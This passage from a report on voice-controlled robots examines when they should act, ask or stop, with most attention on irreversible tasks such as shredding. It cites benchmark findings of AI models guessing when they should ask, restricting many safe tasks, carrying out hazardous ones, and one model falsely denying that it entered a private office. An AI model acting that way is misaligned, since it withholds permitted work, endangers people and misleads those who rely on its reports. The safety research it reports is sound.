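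A robot can also ask less often by paying attention to what people are doing. *Improved Inference of Human Intent by Combining Plan Recognition and Language Feedback* (2023) describes software that tracks a person's progress through a task and asks only when the answer seems useful. In simulation, the software was about as accurate as a version that always asked, while asking 68% fewer questions.

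The best way to prevent habituation is probably to stop asking about reversible actions. A robot that gets 20 commands a day and confirms every one asks 7,300 questions a year. If only one command in a hundred has irreversible effects and the robot confirms only those, it asks 73, or one or two a week. It can carry out the rest without asking and make mistakes easy to correct. A lamp turned on by mistake can be switched off with a word, so there's little reason to ask first.

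Even with so few questions, the robot will usually have understood the command correctly, so it should ask in a way that is hard to answer without thinking. It can hold up the top sheet and ask, "Shred this contract, or keep it?" If the owner says only "yes", the robot should keep the contract and ask again. Someone whose speech is hard to recognise could point, nod or press a switch instead.

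## What can still be done once the machine has started to move?

Even a confirmed command can turn out to be wrong after the robot has set off. The owner may remember a letter at the bottom of the pile, or notice that the robot has picked up the wrong one. Whether the correction comes in time depends largely on the order of the robot's steps. With *late commitment*, the robot starts with steps it can undo and delays the irreversible one until the speaker has finished and had time to correct the command.

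Shredding divides easily into such steps:

| Step | What a "no" at this point can save |
|---|---|
| Drive to the desk | Everything, since nothing has changed |
| Photograph the desk and pick up the papers | Everything, if the robot puts them back as they were |
| Carry them to the shredder | Everything, after a trip back |
| Pause with the papers in a tray | Everything, and the owner can check the pile |
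| Feed in the papers one sheet at a time | Only the sheets still in the tray |

The robot can take the first three steps on fairly weak evidence, because a mistake wastes a minute at most. If collecting and carrying the papers takes 30 seconds, the owner has that time to object without the robot standing idle. In the last step, the robot can give the owner more time by feeding in one sheet at a time. If the owner says "stop" after the first page of a 20-page contract, the other 19 pages are saved, including the signature page if the robot leaves it until last.

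### Holding back the irreversible step

In the simulation by Latif and colleagues described earlier, waiting for the end of a risky request prevented most actions based on words the speaker went on to correct. The researchers themselves set the length of each request at two seconds and the share containing a correction at 15%, and they consider the result a hypothesis until recorded audio confirms it. Confirming it would require recordings of people naturally correcting themselves, detailed enough to test when the software should commit to an action.

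Tests with human recordings show that acting too early is a problem, at least for voice agents without bodies. In *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* (2026), the best system, OpenAI's GPT-Realtime, failed 41% of the requests in which speakers changed their minds partway through. A system that first transcribed the speech failed 82%. The systems tended to fill in a detail, such as a date, before the speaker corrected it, and then didn't replace it. The published scores are all consistent with a set of just 17 such requests, so the exact rates are uncertain.

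Staging the action helps with second thoughts that come ten seconds after a command, whereas waiting for the end of the sentence does not. *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) applies staging to repair and delivery robots on the Moon, which take no spoken commands. The robots' software carries out reversible steps on the planner's assumptions. Before an irreversible step, it has to verify every condition the step depends on.

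In one mission, a rover needs a spare power module, and the only good ones are inside working units. Pulling one out permanently damages the connector, so the rover needs permission from Earth, which takes about five minutes. It sends the request and removes the failed module from the dead unit while it waits.

This method took no hazardous action in 21,000 simulated trials, while a method that always acted on its assumptions took hazardous actions in 7% of them. Its median run took 1.10 times as long as the fastest run on the same mission, compared with 1.50 times for a method that verified the conditions for every action, so most of the safety came from checking a few steps.

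The perfect record depended on sensors that were always accurate. A home robot that checks its owner's wishes by listening can mishear them, which is another reason to put a button on the shredder.

Some robots start moving before the speaker has finished. *Premover* (Park, Jeong and Gong, 2026) tested this on a small robot arm with computer-generated speech. Across 100 trials of simple tasks, starting immediately cut the success rate from 81% to 66% and saved no time. When a separate model determined whether the arm had heard enough to begin, the arm finished in 49.7 seconds on average instead of 60.5. Its success rate was 86%, although the improvement over 81% could be due to chance.

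If the words so far fit several objects, Premover can predict a movement for each and carry out only the opening part they share. A shredding robot could likewise drive to the desk, without touching either pile, while its owner is still describing which one to take.

### VoiceGuard: checks between speech and movement

Xiao and Cossovich (2026), in *VoiceGuard*, describe a voice-controlled arm beside a wheelchair tray. The arm brings things close to a person who often can't push it away, and carers may be talking nearby. A command goes through four stages:

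1. A laptop runs two detectors. One listens for the wake phrase "Hey Rudi", and the other listens constantly for "stop" and "pause". The system sends audio to the cloud only after it hears the wake phrase.
2. A language model that accepts audio, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, turns the request into a structured form. For "bring the cup up so I can drink", it enters the cup as the target and the user's mouth as the destination.
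3. A program with fixed rules makes five checks. The form must match a supported function. It must name one clear target and destination. The arm must have a trained routine for the task and authorisation to do it. The arm must be ready, with the target in view and no interruption in progress. Finally, the step size, speed and reach must be within set limits.
4. If the form passes, the model that moves the arm receives a fixed instruction from its training. It never receives the user's own words.

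If the target or destination is missing or ambiguous, as in "Bring that", the system asks a question. If any other check fails, it declines without moving.

The system responded correctly to 55 of 60 utterances, including ambiguous requests and remarks meant for someone else. The arm completed 16 of 20 deliveries, and most of the failures were missed grasps. It halted for all 20 "stop" commands, and its last joint stopped moving a median of 210 milliseconds after the word ended.

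These are good results for a prototype, but the test was easy. The first author spoke all 60 utterances, only lab members took part, the tray was fixed, and the arm used routines it had already learned. Twenty successes out of 20 are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 14%, which is far too high for an emergency stop. The researchers didn't measure how often the arm stopped when nobody had asked it to. They plan a study with wheelchair users, and the detectors may recognise some of these users' speech less well.

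VoiceGuard's five checks also don't detect whether the user wanted the action. If the language model missed the "Don't" in "Don't bring the cup", the form would still be complete and the arm would move. Because the system handles only four kinds of request, the user would just get an unwanted cup. All five checks take place before the arm moves, so a version that could operate a shredder would need another check just before the first sheet went in.

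### Why "stop" needs its own route

VoiceGuard sends "stop" straight from the detector to the arm's controller, bypassing the language model and the five checks. Since a needless halt usually does little harm, a robot also shouldn't check who is speaking before it halts. Anyone who sees a child's fingers near the shredder should be able to stop it, even a visitor who has no right to order a contract shredded.

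"Stop" also has to bypass the model that controls movement, because these models are poor at staying still. Many new robots use *vision-language-action models*, which turn camera images and an instruction directly into movements. *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* (2026) tested six versions with an empty instruction. All six started moving in every trial, and five went on to complete an unrequested task in 30.5% to 94% of trials.

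Training a model to obey an instruction to stay still doesn't reliably make it stop once it is moving. *DeRail* (2026) trained a model to obey "remain still", but the model often kept moving when it received that instruction partway through a task. If the camera showed the gripper close to an object, the model tended to continue the grasp. A controller that cuts off the model's movement commands doesn't depend on how the model interprets "stop".

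A robot can also keep moving after it receives the signal. *CoEvolve* (2026) reports a test in which two humanoid robots had to carry a load 25 centimetres. The software triggered a stop after 19 centimetres, and the robots received the signal within about 15 milliseconds, but the load travelled another 47 centimetres. This was a single run, and the researchers didn't identify the cause, but it shows why developers should measure the time until movement ends, as the VoiceGuard team did. Even with VoiceGuard's response time, an arm moving at 25 centimetres a second would cover about 5 centimetres after the user finished saying "stop".

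A sensitive detector can halt the robot by mistake when it picks up a television, a child's game or a conversation about bus stops. Developers could require more evidence, such as a second "stop" or a match with the owner's voice, but either would delay or block some genuine stops. If repeating the word takes a second, that arm moves another 25 centimetres. Steinberg and Gal (2026) found in *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-Controlled Robots* that rules which reduced false halts also weakened robots' response to real hazards.

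Making false stops less annoying is usually better than making all stops harder to trigger. The robot can hold its position, say that it heard "stop", and continue when its owner says "OK". Developers still need to count false stops, because an owner who gets tired of them may turn the detector off. A stop button is also essential, since the robot's motors or a noisy room may drown out the word.

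### When stopping is dangerous

If a robot is holding a pan of hot oil over someone when it hears "stop", freezing would leave the oil above them, and cutting power to the arm may make it sag and spill the oil. The robot should instead interpret "stop" as "make this safe as quickly as possible", perhaps by moving the pan away from the person and lowering it onto a clear surface.

An abrupt stop on a motorway could cause a crash. The earlier threshold of about 0.1% for obeying a possible "stop" applies when ignoring a real one is 1,000 times as bad as a needless pause. If a needless emergency stop is half as bad as ignoring a real "stop", the threshold rises to about 33%. A car that detects a possible "stop" should generally leave emergency braking to the driver and its collision sensors. If it is driving itself, it could slow down gently and look for a safe place to pull over.

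Developers can decide in advance where a task can safely pause. In the CIRRA system for household robots, Zhang and colleagues label each step according to whether the robot can stop immediately, can stop at the next safe point, or must finish the step. Stopping at the wrong moment could make the robot drop what it is holding. In 125 trials on a humanoid robot, CIRRA always interrupted a step at the right moment for a new instruction. The best of the three comparison planners did so 51.6% of the time on average, but none of the three used the labels.

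Developers can get these labels wrong. For example, they might label shredding a whole pile as a single step that the robot must finish, when it could safely stop after any sheet. Labels written for ordinary instructions also shouldn't delay an emergency stop unless continuing is clearly safer than halting.

### New instructions during a task

People who interrupt a robot often want it to do something different rather than freeze. If the robot says "Shredding the papers now" and its owner says "Wait", the software could make the robot stop talking but let the shredding continue. Xu and colleagues point out that stopping speech and cancelling an action are separate decisions. During an irreversible task, an interruption should also pause the action until the robot works out what the person wants.

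When CIRRA receives a new instruction, it can add the request to the work it is already doing in the same place, leave it until later, ask a question, or do it first. In the trials with the humanoid, it chose the right response 95.6% of the time, excluding trials in which the robot failed to grasp something.

When CIRRA adds an ordinary request to its plan, it keeps every existing step in its original order. This prevents it from dropping the laundry task when someone asks for a glass of water, but it doesn't work for corrections. If the owner says "Keep the contracts" while the robot is carrying them to the shredder, the robot has to delete the shredding step. A planner that only adds steps could schedule "keep the contracts" after the shredding. The robot should also treat any earlier "yes" as cancelled once a new instruction affects the same papers.

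Even if the planner understands the correction, the arm may not follow it. *VITA-E* (2025) describes a robot that obeyed an emergency stop in all 30 trials but switched to a new task in only 93.3%. In the failures, it replied aloud but kept doing the original task. An owner who heard the reply might reasonably assume the robot had obeyed.

Late corrections are especially likely to fail. *Causeway* (2026) tested a real robot arm that completed individual tasks 80% to 100% of the time. It completed the new task 42.9% of the time when the instruction changed as the arm approached the first object, but only 14.3% of the time when the instruction changed just before the grasp. When it failed, the arm either stalled or continued towards the first object.

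*DeRail* suggests a reason. In training, a gripper close to an object nearly always goes on to pick it up, so the model learns to follow what the camera shows and gives too little weight to the new words. The researchers' remedy asks the model for two movements, one for the new instruction and one for the task that is pulling the arm off course. It then exaggerates the difference:

corrected movement = new + w × (new − old)

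Suppose the new instruction would move the arm 1 centimetre left and 4 forward, while the old one would move it 5 centimetres straight forward. With w = 2, the arm instead moves 3 centimetres left and 2 forward. The full method can correct for several tasks at once, and it increases w when the arm is close to the path it usually follows for the unwanted task.

In one set of simulated tasks, this raised the π0.5 model's success rate from 5.8% to 54.6%. For the instruction changes that came latest, the rate rose only from 0.8% to 14.2%. These rates are too low to protect anything valuable. When a correction affects an irreversible step, the robot should halt through the separate stop route, move its arm clear, and only then begin the new task.

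### Checking the result and repairing mistakes

After acting, a robot needs to find out what happened. Xu and colleagues describe a cycle in which the system carries out an action, observes the result, compares it with the intended one, and recovers or compensates if they differ. It then tells the user the outcome. They warn that a report of success from the component that made the decision isn't independent evidence. A robot that says "Done" because its software sent the right commands may have shredded the wrong pile. It should look at the desk again after shredding the first sheet instead of waiting until the end.

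Correcting a mistake is harder in a home than on a computer. *Revisable by Design* notes that a software agent can always discard its own plans and beliefs, but can reverse only some of its effects on the world. According to *Multimodal Embodied Agents* (2026), a failed physical action may move or damage things, use up supplies or disable a tool, without leaving a complete record of what changed. The photograph of the desk provides part of that record.

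Waghmare and Sufi argue that having an undo command doesn't justify letting an agent act alone. Someone has to verify that the recovery works, and the recovery must not destroy later work. If the robot took the papers and the owner has since spread out a tax return in their place, putting the pile back could make a new mess. The Lynk & Co driver found that a voice command could turn the headlights off but not on again. Before developers treat any action as reversible, they should test the reverse action in the conditions where people will need it.

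If recovery would be impossible or too costly, Canonaco and colleagues suggest that the agent hand the decision to a person before acting. Another option is to change the task to make recovery possible. For example, a robot could hold papers in a locked bin for a day before shredding them, as long as the owner can open the bin. This avoids the problems with scanning each page before shredding it, which would preserve a copy of something the owner wanted to destroy and still lose an original signature.

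When a robot can't undo a mistake, it should say so immediately, because someone may still be able to limit the harm. If it has put the wrong pill in a glass of milk, saying "Don't drink the milk" is much more useful than apologizing after the person has drunk it. The robot should also tell a carer if the person may not have heard the warning.

The robot may misunderstand the correction too, since "Put them back" could refer to the contracts, the junk mail or both. After halting, the robot should say what it is about to do ("I'll put the contracts back on the desk") and again start with a step it can undo.

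## How well do present systems choose between acting and asking?

Present systems sometimes act when they should ask, and sometimes hold back when they could safely act. When an instruction is ambiguous, many models that plan a robot's actions pick an object and carry on. The newest models rarely accept a harmful instruction, but they restrict many safe ones. Voice agents often act on remarks meant for somebody else. Most of this evidence comes from written instructions or from software without a body, so it only partly shows how a robot would handle a spoken command.

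### When a mishearing hides the danger

The most direct evidence comes from Jia and Lemon's 2026 paper. *When Robots Mishear Us* added simulated speech recognition errors to instructions from two safety tests. SafeAgentBench tests whether a model plans tasks safely around hazards in the home. POEX tests whether someone can trick a model into producing a harmful plan that a robot could carry out. Jia and Lemon found that recognition errors can lead models to accept and carry out harmful instructions.

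A model that refuses dangerous requests has to recognise the danger in the words it receives. Suppose someone says "Pour the bleach into the soup" and the recogniser transcribes "bleach" as "peach". The transcript contains no dangerous word, and if the only bottle on the counter holds bleach, the model may interpret the command as referring to that bottle. A safety check on the transcript alone would miss the danger, but a check on the bottle before the robot pours could catch it.

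The simulated errors show what can go wrong, but not how often it would happen in a real kitchen. The study also concerns instructions that were harmful to begin with, so it doesn't cover cases where the system misses the word "Don't" and the remaining command sounds harmless.

### Guessing instead of asking

*The Yes-Man Syndrome* (Yeke, Temirel and colleagues, 2026) tested six models as robot planners on written instructions, which avoided speech recognition errors. Each of the 6,069 instructions came with a photograph from a robotics dataset. The right response to every instruction was to *abstain*, which meant asking a question or explaining the problem instead of producing a plan. Some instructions mentioned an object that wasn't there. Others could refer to several objects, contradicted themselves or asked for something physically impossible, such as putting a keyboard inside a cup.

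The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, abstained 39.0% of the time. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, which Google designed for robots, abstained 16.5% of the time, and Qwen 3.5 27B only 9.2%. On average, the six models abstained for 41.3% of the instructions about a missing object, such as a rubber duck that was not on the table, but for only 2.6% of those that fitted several objects. When there were several wooden blocks, for example, they almost always chose one.

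It is fair to count that as a failure even though moving the wrong block does no harm, because the earlier arithmetic supports asking. With a gain of 1 for the right action and a penalty of 0.3 for asking, the robot should act only if it is at least 70% likely to be right, even if a wrong action carries no penalty. A guess between two equally likely blocks is right only 50% of the time. The robot should guess only if either option would do, which is rarely true of two piles of paper beside a shredder.

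Yeke and colleagues used another model to sort GPT-5.4's failures by cause. GPT-5.4 arbitrarily picked one plausible target in 964 cases, treated a doubtful object as if the photograph confirmed it in 702, and invented a target in 430. Using a larger version of GPT-5.4 made little difference, and telling the model to reason for longer made it abstain less. The researchers suggest that extra reasoning helps a model find a way around the problem instead of recognising that it can't act. Robot makers therefore shouldn't assume that a model that reasons for longer will be more careful with irreversible actions such as shredding.

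Changing the models' prompts helped much more. When the researchers told the models that they could abstain, and when to do so, Gemini Robotics-ER's rate on a sample of 1,000 instructions rose from 18.2% to 90.8%, and GPT-5.4 Mini's rose from 15.4% to 88.3%. Adding worked examples raised the rates slightly further, to 93.6% and 88.6%. The models could evidently recognise most of the problems, but by default they tried to carry out most of the instructions anyway.

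However, a robot that refused every instruction would have scored 100% on this test. Because the test included no ordinary commands, we can't tell how much of the improvement came from better judgement and how much from a general reluctance to act.

*AgentAbstain*, a test for text agents without bodies, pairs each task with a slightly altered version that the agent should not carry out. According to Latif and colleagues, the best of 17 leading models handled both versions correctly only 59.5% of the time. On average, accuracy was 21 percentage points higher on the tasks that the agents should have carried out. Some agents took an irreversible action before recognising that they should have stopped. A robot that made the same mistake could shred a contract before noticing that it was signed.

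### Leading models restrict many safe tasks

*EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested models on safe and unsafe tasks. Each of 1,092 "snapshot" tasks combined a written instruction with one computer-generated image of a robot's surroundings. Another 540 "trajectory" tasks used a sequence of two to eight images to show what the robot had already done.

For a snapshot, the model had to choose between going ahead, refusing, asking a question, and going ahead with precautions. The trajectory tasks added two more options, recovering from a failure and calling a person. A response counted as fully correct only if the model chose the right option, identified the risk or the missing information, and proposed a suitable next step. These are some of the results for snapshots:

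| Model | Fully correct | Went ahead with a harmful task | Went ahead when it should have refused, asked or taken precautions | Restricted a safe task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 56.1% | 0.0% | 4.6% | 49.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 55.8% | 0.4% | 6.5% | 41.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 51.5% | 0.0% | 5.2% | 47.0% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 37.3% | 18.0% | 64.7% | 1.9% |
| MiMo-Embodied-7B | 35.8% | 25.2% | 66.1% | 1.5% |

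The small models in the last two rows almost never restricted a safe task, but they went ahead with about two-thirds of the tasks that called for a refusal, a question or precautions. This is a problem for makers who want a robot to work offline, since small models are the easiest to run on the robot itself. MiMo-Embodied-7B, a model designed for robots, still went ahead with a quarter of the harmful tasks.

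The leading models made the opposite mistake. Claude Opus 5.5 restricted 49.2% of the safe tasks, where a restriction is any response other than simply going ahead, from refusing to adding an unnecessary precaution such as moving more slowly. At the snapshot rates, a robot given 20 safe commands a day would restrict between eight and ten of them. Cui and colleagues filled their scenes with hazards and near-hazards, so the rate in an ordinary living room should be lower. If many of those restrictions were questions, though, the owner could soon start saying "yes" without listening.

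The leading models were good at recognising when to ask. In the trajectory tasks that called for a question, GPT-6 Astra chose to ask 92% of the time and Claude Opus 5.5 89% of the time. Some of their questions missed the point, so Astra's response was fully correct in about 82% of these tasks and Opus's in about 78%.

This is much higher than the 2.6% that Yeke and colleagues found for ambiguous objects. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the models are newer and the trajectories include other kinds of missing information. Another likely reason for the difference is that Cui and colleagues required the model to choose from a list that included asking. In the earlier test, telling a model that it could abstain had a similarly large effect. The list can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen3.5-35B-A3B had the same options and chose to ask in only 12% of the cases that needed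 a question. But adding "ask" to the list is easy, and a robot maker has no good reason to leave it out.

The trajectory tasks also tested whether models could tell a reversible failure from an irreversible one. A robot was supposed to recover by itself only if the failure had done no irreversible harm and the robot had a workable remedy. Otherwise it was supposed to call a person. Claude Opus 5.5 called a person unnecessarily in 22.2% of the recoverable cases. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B made the more dangerous error, trying to fix the failure itself in 84.9% of the cases that needed a person.

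Safety training can make a model accept fewer harmful tasks but restrict more safe ones. Cui and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B on safety examples, which raised its score on snapshots from 37.3% to 52.2% and cut its acceptance of harmful tasks from 18.0% to zero. But on trajectories, the share of safe tasks it restricted rose from 47.4% to 71.9%, and the share of recoverable failures it handed over to a person rose from 7.1% to 55.6%. Someone who saw only the improved overall score might not notice that the robot had become much less useful.

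None of these models should be expected to reach 100%, because people don't fully agree on the right response either. When three more experts labelled a sample of the tasks, their majority choice matched the official answer on 94.0% of snapshots and 91.7% of trajectories. The best models still fall well short of that level of agreement. Claude Opus 5.5 chose the right type of response on 72.6% of snapshots, and that figure doesn't take into account whether its reasons or its proposed next step were right.

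### Answering well and acting well

A model that chooses correctly when it looks at a picture may behave differently when it controls a robot. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five Claude models on six everyday situations. The models nearly always behaved safely when the situations were described in writing, but when they controlled a simulated robot, they often misunderstood their surroundings and were much less safe. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a knife to a toddler in 30 of 100 simulations.

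The researchers designed these situations to provoke failures, so the rates don't predict how often a robot would do this in a home. The contrast between the two forms matters more, because a model can read in a written description that a toddler is in the room, while a robot has to notice the toddler itself. Similarly, the EmbodiSafety scores probably overstate how well a robot would choose in a real home, because each image had passed a check that the important objects were clearly visible.

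They also found that in 62 of 100 simulations, Claude Fable 5.1 denied having entered a private office although it knew or suspected that it had. An owner who wants to know whether a robot shredded the contracts therefore needs a better source than the robot's own answer, such as a camera image of the tray.

Tests on physical robots have produced similar results. *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) describes RoboHarm, a test by the group Robocurve in which GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and MolmoAct2 controlled real two-armed robots and received five deliberately hazardous tasks. The models explicitly refused in only 22 of 300 trials, and 20 of those were one model refusing one task. If Robocurve divided the trials evenly, that model refused that task every time, and the other 14 combinations of model and task produced two refusals in 280 trials.

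A robot can also fail at a harmful task without refusing it, for example by dropping the knife, so the number of refusals doesn't show how many trials would have caused harm. But GPT-6 Astra accepted only 0.4% of the harmful snapshot tasks in EmbodiSafety. Either the RoboHarm tasks were much harder to recognise as harmful, or models refuse less readily when they produce movements instead of choosing from a list. Either way, a maker can't rely on a good score in a written test as evidence that a real arm will be safe.

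### Voice agents and remarks meant for someone else

Tests of voice agents use real or simulated speech, but the agents have no body. One of the best known, τ-Voice, has 278 simulated customer-service tasks. Latif and colleagues report that a text agent completed 85% of the tasks, while voice agents that can listen and talk at the same time completed 31% to 51% with clean audio and 26% to 38% with realistic noise.

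Noise caused only part of the shortfall, since the voice agents already did much worse than the text agent on clean recordings. The text agent also used a reasoning model and didn't have to reply in real time, so the comparison doesn't test hearing alone. Between 79% and 90% of the voice agents' failures were attributed to the agents' own behavior. Customer-service tasks have little in common with housework, so a robot's completion rate could be quite different. The pressure to respond quickly probably applies to robots too, and it leaves less time to check a command.

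An agent that completes many tasks can still judge badly when to speak or act. Ivry, Chang and colleagues (2026) note in *Voice Agents Under Acoustic Stress* that the agent that completed the most τ-Voice tasks in realistic conditions also interrupted the user most often. If a robot cut in the same way on "Shred the papers on the desk once I've copied them", it could destroy the papers before hearing that they had to be copied first.

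Latif and colleagues tested the choice between acting and asking more directly. They put a separate *decision layer* between an audio model and the tools it could use. The model could only propose an action, and the decision layer then chose whether to act, ask, wait or stay silent. It considered three things:

- how likely the speech was to be meant for the assistant, which it estimated by asking the audio model itself
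- how confident the speech recogniser was in the words
- whether the action was high-risk, according to a fixed list that included payments, messages and control of devices.

The main test used WearVox, a set of recordings from smart glasses. It contains 500 genuine requests and 582 examples of *side talk*, which is speech meant for someone else. The researchers adjusted the decision layer on 30% of the recordings and tested it on the other 70%. Because the recordings contain no answers to the agent's questions, the researchers had to assume how often a question would succeed.

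| System | Side talk acted on | Genuine requests served if every question succeeds | Genuine requests served if one question in five fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio model alone | 41.2% | 88.4% | 88.4% |
| Audio model with the best prompt | 19.4% | 84.7% | 84.7% |
| Decision layer | 7.9% | 84.6% | 79.0% |
| Decision layer with a separate detector and several microphones | 4.1% | 86.2% | 81.3% |

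The first two systems never asked questions, so failed questions don't affect them. The best prompt, which told the model to work out who was speaking to whom before it acted, halved the number of mistakes. The decision layer cut them by more than half again.

Versions of the layer that estimated whether speech was meant for the assistant gave similar results, acting on between 7.4% and 9.8% of side talk. A simple set of cutoffs did as well as a more elaborate set of rules. The information a version used mattered much more than its method of deciding. A version that relied only on the recogniser's confidence acted on 36.5% of side talk, even though it asked questions about a quarter of the time. When the researchers removed the information about risk, the agent carried out five times as many high-risk requests with the wrong details, mostly misheard numbers and names.

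For every 100 genuine requests and 100 pieces of side talk, the main decision layer prevented about 33 unwanted actions. If one question in five failed, it also left about nine more genuine requests unfulfilled. That trade-off is very good for a shredder, because shredding can't be undone, but poor for a reading lamp.

The tested decision layers also asked too many questions. They answered roughly 25% to 28% of genuine requests with a question and interrupted 34% to 38% of side talk with one. People talking to each other wouldn't tolerate that for long. If a question to a bystander is counted as being as bad as a wrong low-risk action, the main decision layer does no better overall than the best prompt. The researchers could restore its advantage by making it ask less often. At one setting, it responded to 17.9% of side talk with a question and acted on 13.2%.

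These rates come from glasses, whose microphones sit close to the wearer's mouth. A robot across the room would usually have a weaker recording, and it would also hear people talking to each other while facing it. Nearby speakers facing the wearer were a main cause of the remaining errors, as were short utterances. But the three audio models in the study are older than the best current ones, and a newer model might ignore more side talk without help.

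Even the lowest error rate in the table, 4.1%, is too high for an irreversible action. At that rate, a robot that overheard one remark a week that sounded like a command to shred something would wrongly shred about two documents a year. The shredder would still need its button, but the decision layer is worth having because it removes most of the mistakes with little effort.

### Why a lucky guess should count as a failure

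Many tests score only the final result, so a reckless agent can look good by guessing correctly or correcting its mistakes before anyone checks. According to Ivry and colleagues, benchmarks such as τ-Voice and EVA-Bench measure whether the agent completed the task or left the right values in a database. Other tests check whether the agent asks when information is missing, but not whether it then uses the answer to complete the task.

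Their own method, TRACE, covers the whole exchange. It has five steps, and their example is a request to send a package to "fifteen Oak Street":

1. *Task.* The developer defines the goal and the prohibited actions. Here the goal is one order to number 15. The agent must not order to a wrong address, or order before the user has supplied the number.
2. *Recording.* The developer records the request and marks where the crucial word starts and ends.
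3. *Acoustics.* The developer makes a copy in which silence replaces "fifteen", then checks that nothing else in the recording or the context gives the number away.
4. *Comparison.* The same agent attempts the task once with each version, starting from a fresh conversation each time.
5. *Effects.* The developer compares how often the agent succeeded, broke a rule and recovered from a problem, and how much extra work the user had to do.

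Using the same agent and the same request for both runs separates the effect of the missing word from everything else. If the agent fails with both recordings, poor sound isn't the main problem. The scoring works like this:

| What the agent does | Goal reached? | Broke a rule? | Success? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hears "fifteen" and orders correctly | Yes | No | Yes |
| Misses the number, asks and orders correctly | Yes | No | Yes |
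| Orders to the wrong address, then cancels and reorders after the user objects | Yes | Yes | No |
| Asks for the number, but the user gives up | No | No | No |
| Misses the number and guesses 15 | Yes | Yes | No |

The agent that guessed 15 did what the user wanted, but only by chance. The next user may live at number 50, and giving credit for the guess would encourage developers to build agents that guess. A robot that missed a word in "Shred the junk mail on the desk" and happened to choose the right pile should get no credit for the same reason.

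One reasonable objection is that agents should use context. If the desk holds only junk mail, a robot that fails to hear the words "junk mail" isn't guessing when it shreds the mail. TRACE accounts for this by requiring the developer to check what the agent could have inferred from the remaining evidence before deciding that the agent should have asked.

If an agent orders the wrong package and later cancels the order, it has still failed because the wrong action happened. The harm may be small if the cancellation arrives in time. But a robot can't restore something it has shredded, so a test that didn't count corrected mistakes as failures would miss the errors that matter most for irreversible actions.

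Ivry and colleagues also work through an invented example with ten pairs of recordings to show the calculation. The agent succeeds nine times with the original request and six times with the number removed. It breaks a rule once with the original and twice with the altered copy. Ten pairs would be too few even if the results were real. If three pairs got worse and none got better, a difference that lopsided would occur by chance one time in four.

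In the worked example, the user's replies have no added noise. A real kitchen would be as loud when the robot asked its question as when it heard the command. The robotic wheelchair described earlier misheard the same word in two conversations. Ivry and colleagues acknowledge that a test with noise only in the opening request may miss such failures. A developer could easily extend the method by altering the recording of the reply too.

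*Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (2026) defines two more measures that would suit a robot. *Confirmation recall* is the share of necessary questions that the agent asked. *Irreversible action safety* is the share of irreversible actions that the agent took only after the user explicitly confirmed them. The paper treats any score below 100% on this second measure as a critical failure.

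That is a sensible standard, but an agent could meet it by asking about everything, so developers should report the number of unnecessary questions too. The measure also counts every "yes" equally, whether the user listened to the question or answered from habit.

### The test that nobody has run

No published test seems to combine natural speech, a physical robot, irreversible tasks and ordinary users.

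Xiao and Cossovich tested the choice between acting, asking and declining on VoiceGuard, a physical robot arm mounted on a wheelchair, but only with members of their own laboratory. Their study with wheelchair users, now under ethics review, will examine how people phrase their requests and how they respond when the arm asks a question, which is the evidence designers most lack.

The arm in *Architecting Large Action Models for Human-in-the-Loop Intelligent Robots* passed a command to its planner only after the speaker finished with the word "execute". This simple rule helps stop the arm from acting too early and filters out most conversation. But the arm could not ask about a doubtful command. Only three speakers were tested, so the true average recognition accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 92% to 100%.

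*VoicePilot* (2024), an older study, had people give their own spoken commands to Obi, a robot that feeds its user. Some people started talking before the beep that followed the wake phrase, a problem that a prepared script avoids. The robot missed their first few words, which in another command could include "Don't".

Participants reported whether each command had worked, and they were sometimes wrong. Some thought the robot hadn't changed its behaviour when it had, and others thought it had obeyed when it was running the wrong program. This happened most often with changes of speed or scoop size, which are hard to see. So a test of irreversible actions shouldn't rely on users to notice mistakes.

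| Test | How the machine received instructions | What acted | What the test measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| *When Robots Mishear Us* | Text with simulated recognition errors | Models for controlling robots | Acceptance of harmful instructions |
| Yeke and colleagues | Written text | Planning models shown photographs | Abstaining when the robot shouldn't act |
| Cui and colleagues | Written text | Planning models shown generated images | Choice of response and next step |
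| Latif and colleagues | Recorded speech | Software agent | Acting, asking or staying silent |
| Xiao and Cossovich | Live speech from a researcher | Real arm | Choice of response, deliveries and stops |
| *Architecting Large Action Models for Human-in-the-Loop Intelligent Robots* | Live speech from three people | Real arm | Commands that reached the planner correctly |
| *VoicePilot* | Live speech from study participants | Real feeding robot | Success as reported by the participants |

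Combining these results can't fill the gap. A model that asks 92% of the time when it reads an ambiguous instruction may ask less often when the speech recogniser has turned that instruction into a clear but wrong one. We also can't tell from recordings whether a tired owner would have answered the robot's question correctly.

Researchers could run the missing test without destroying anything valuable. They could give households a robot and a bladeless shredder that records each sheet and drops it into a locked box. The papers could include documents supplied by the researchers, with a small payment for each important one that stayed out of the box, to give people a reason to pay attention. The researchers would compare recordings of what people said with what ended up in the box. They would also need to count unnecessary questions, ignored requests and confirmations that people gave by mistake.

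The main difficulty would be collecting enough commands. At the earlier estimate of 73 irreversible commands per household each year, about 41 households would take a year to produce the 3,000 error-free commands needed to show a failure rate below one in a thousand. Researchers could reach that number faster by playing recorded commands to the robot through a loudspeaker. This would test its speech recognition and its choices between acting and asking, but the owners' answers to its questions would still have to come from real homes.
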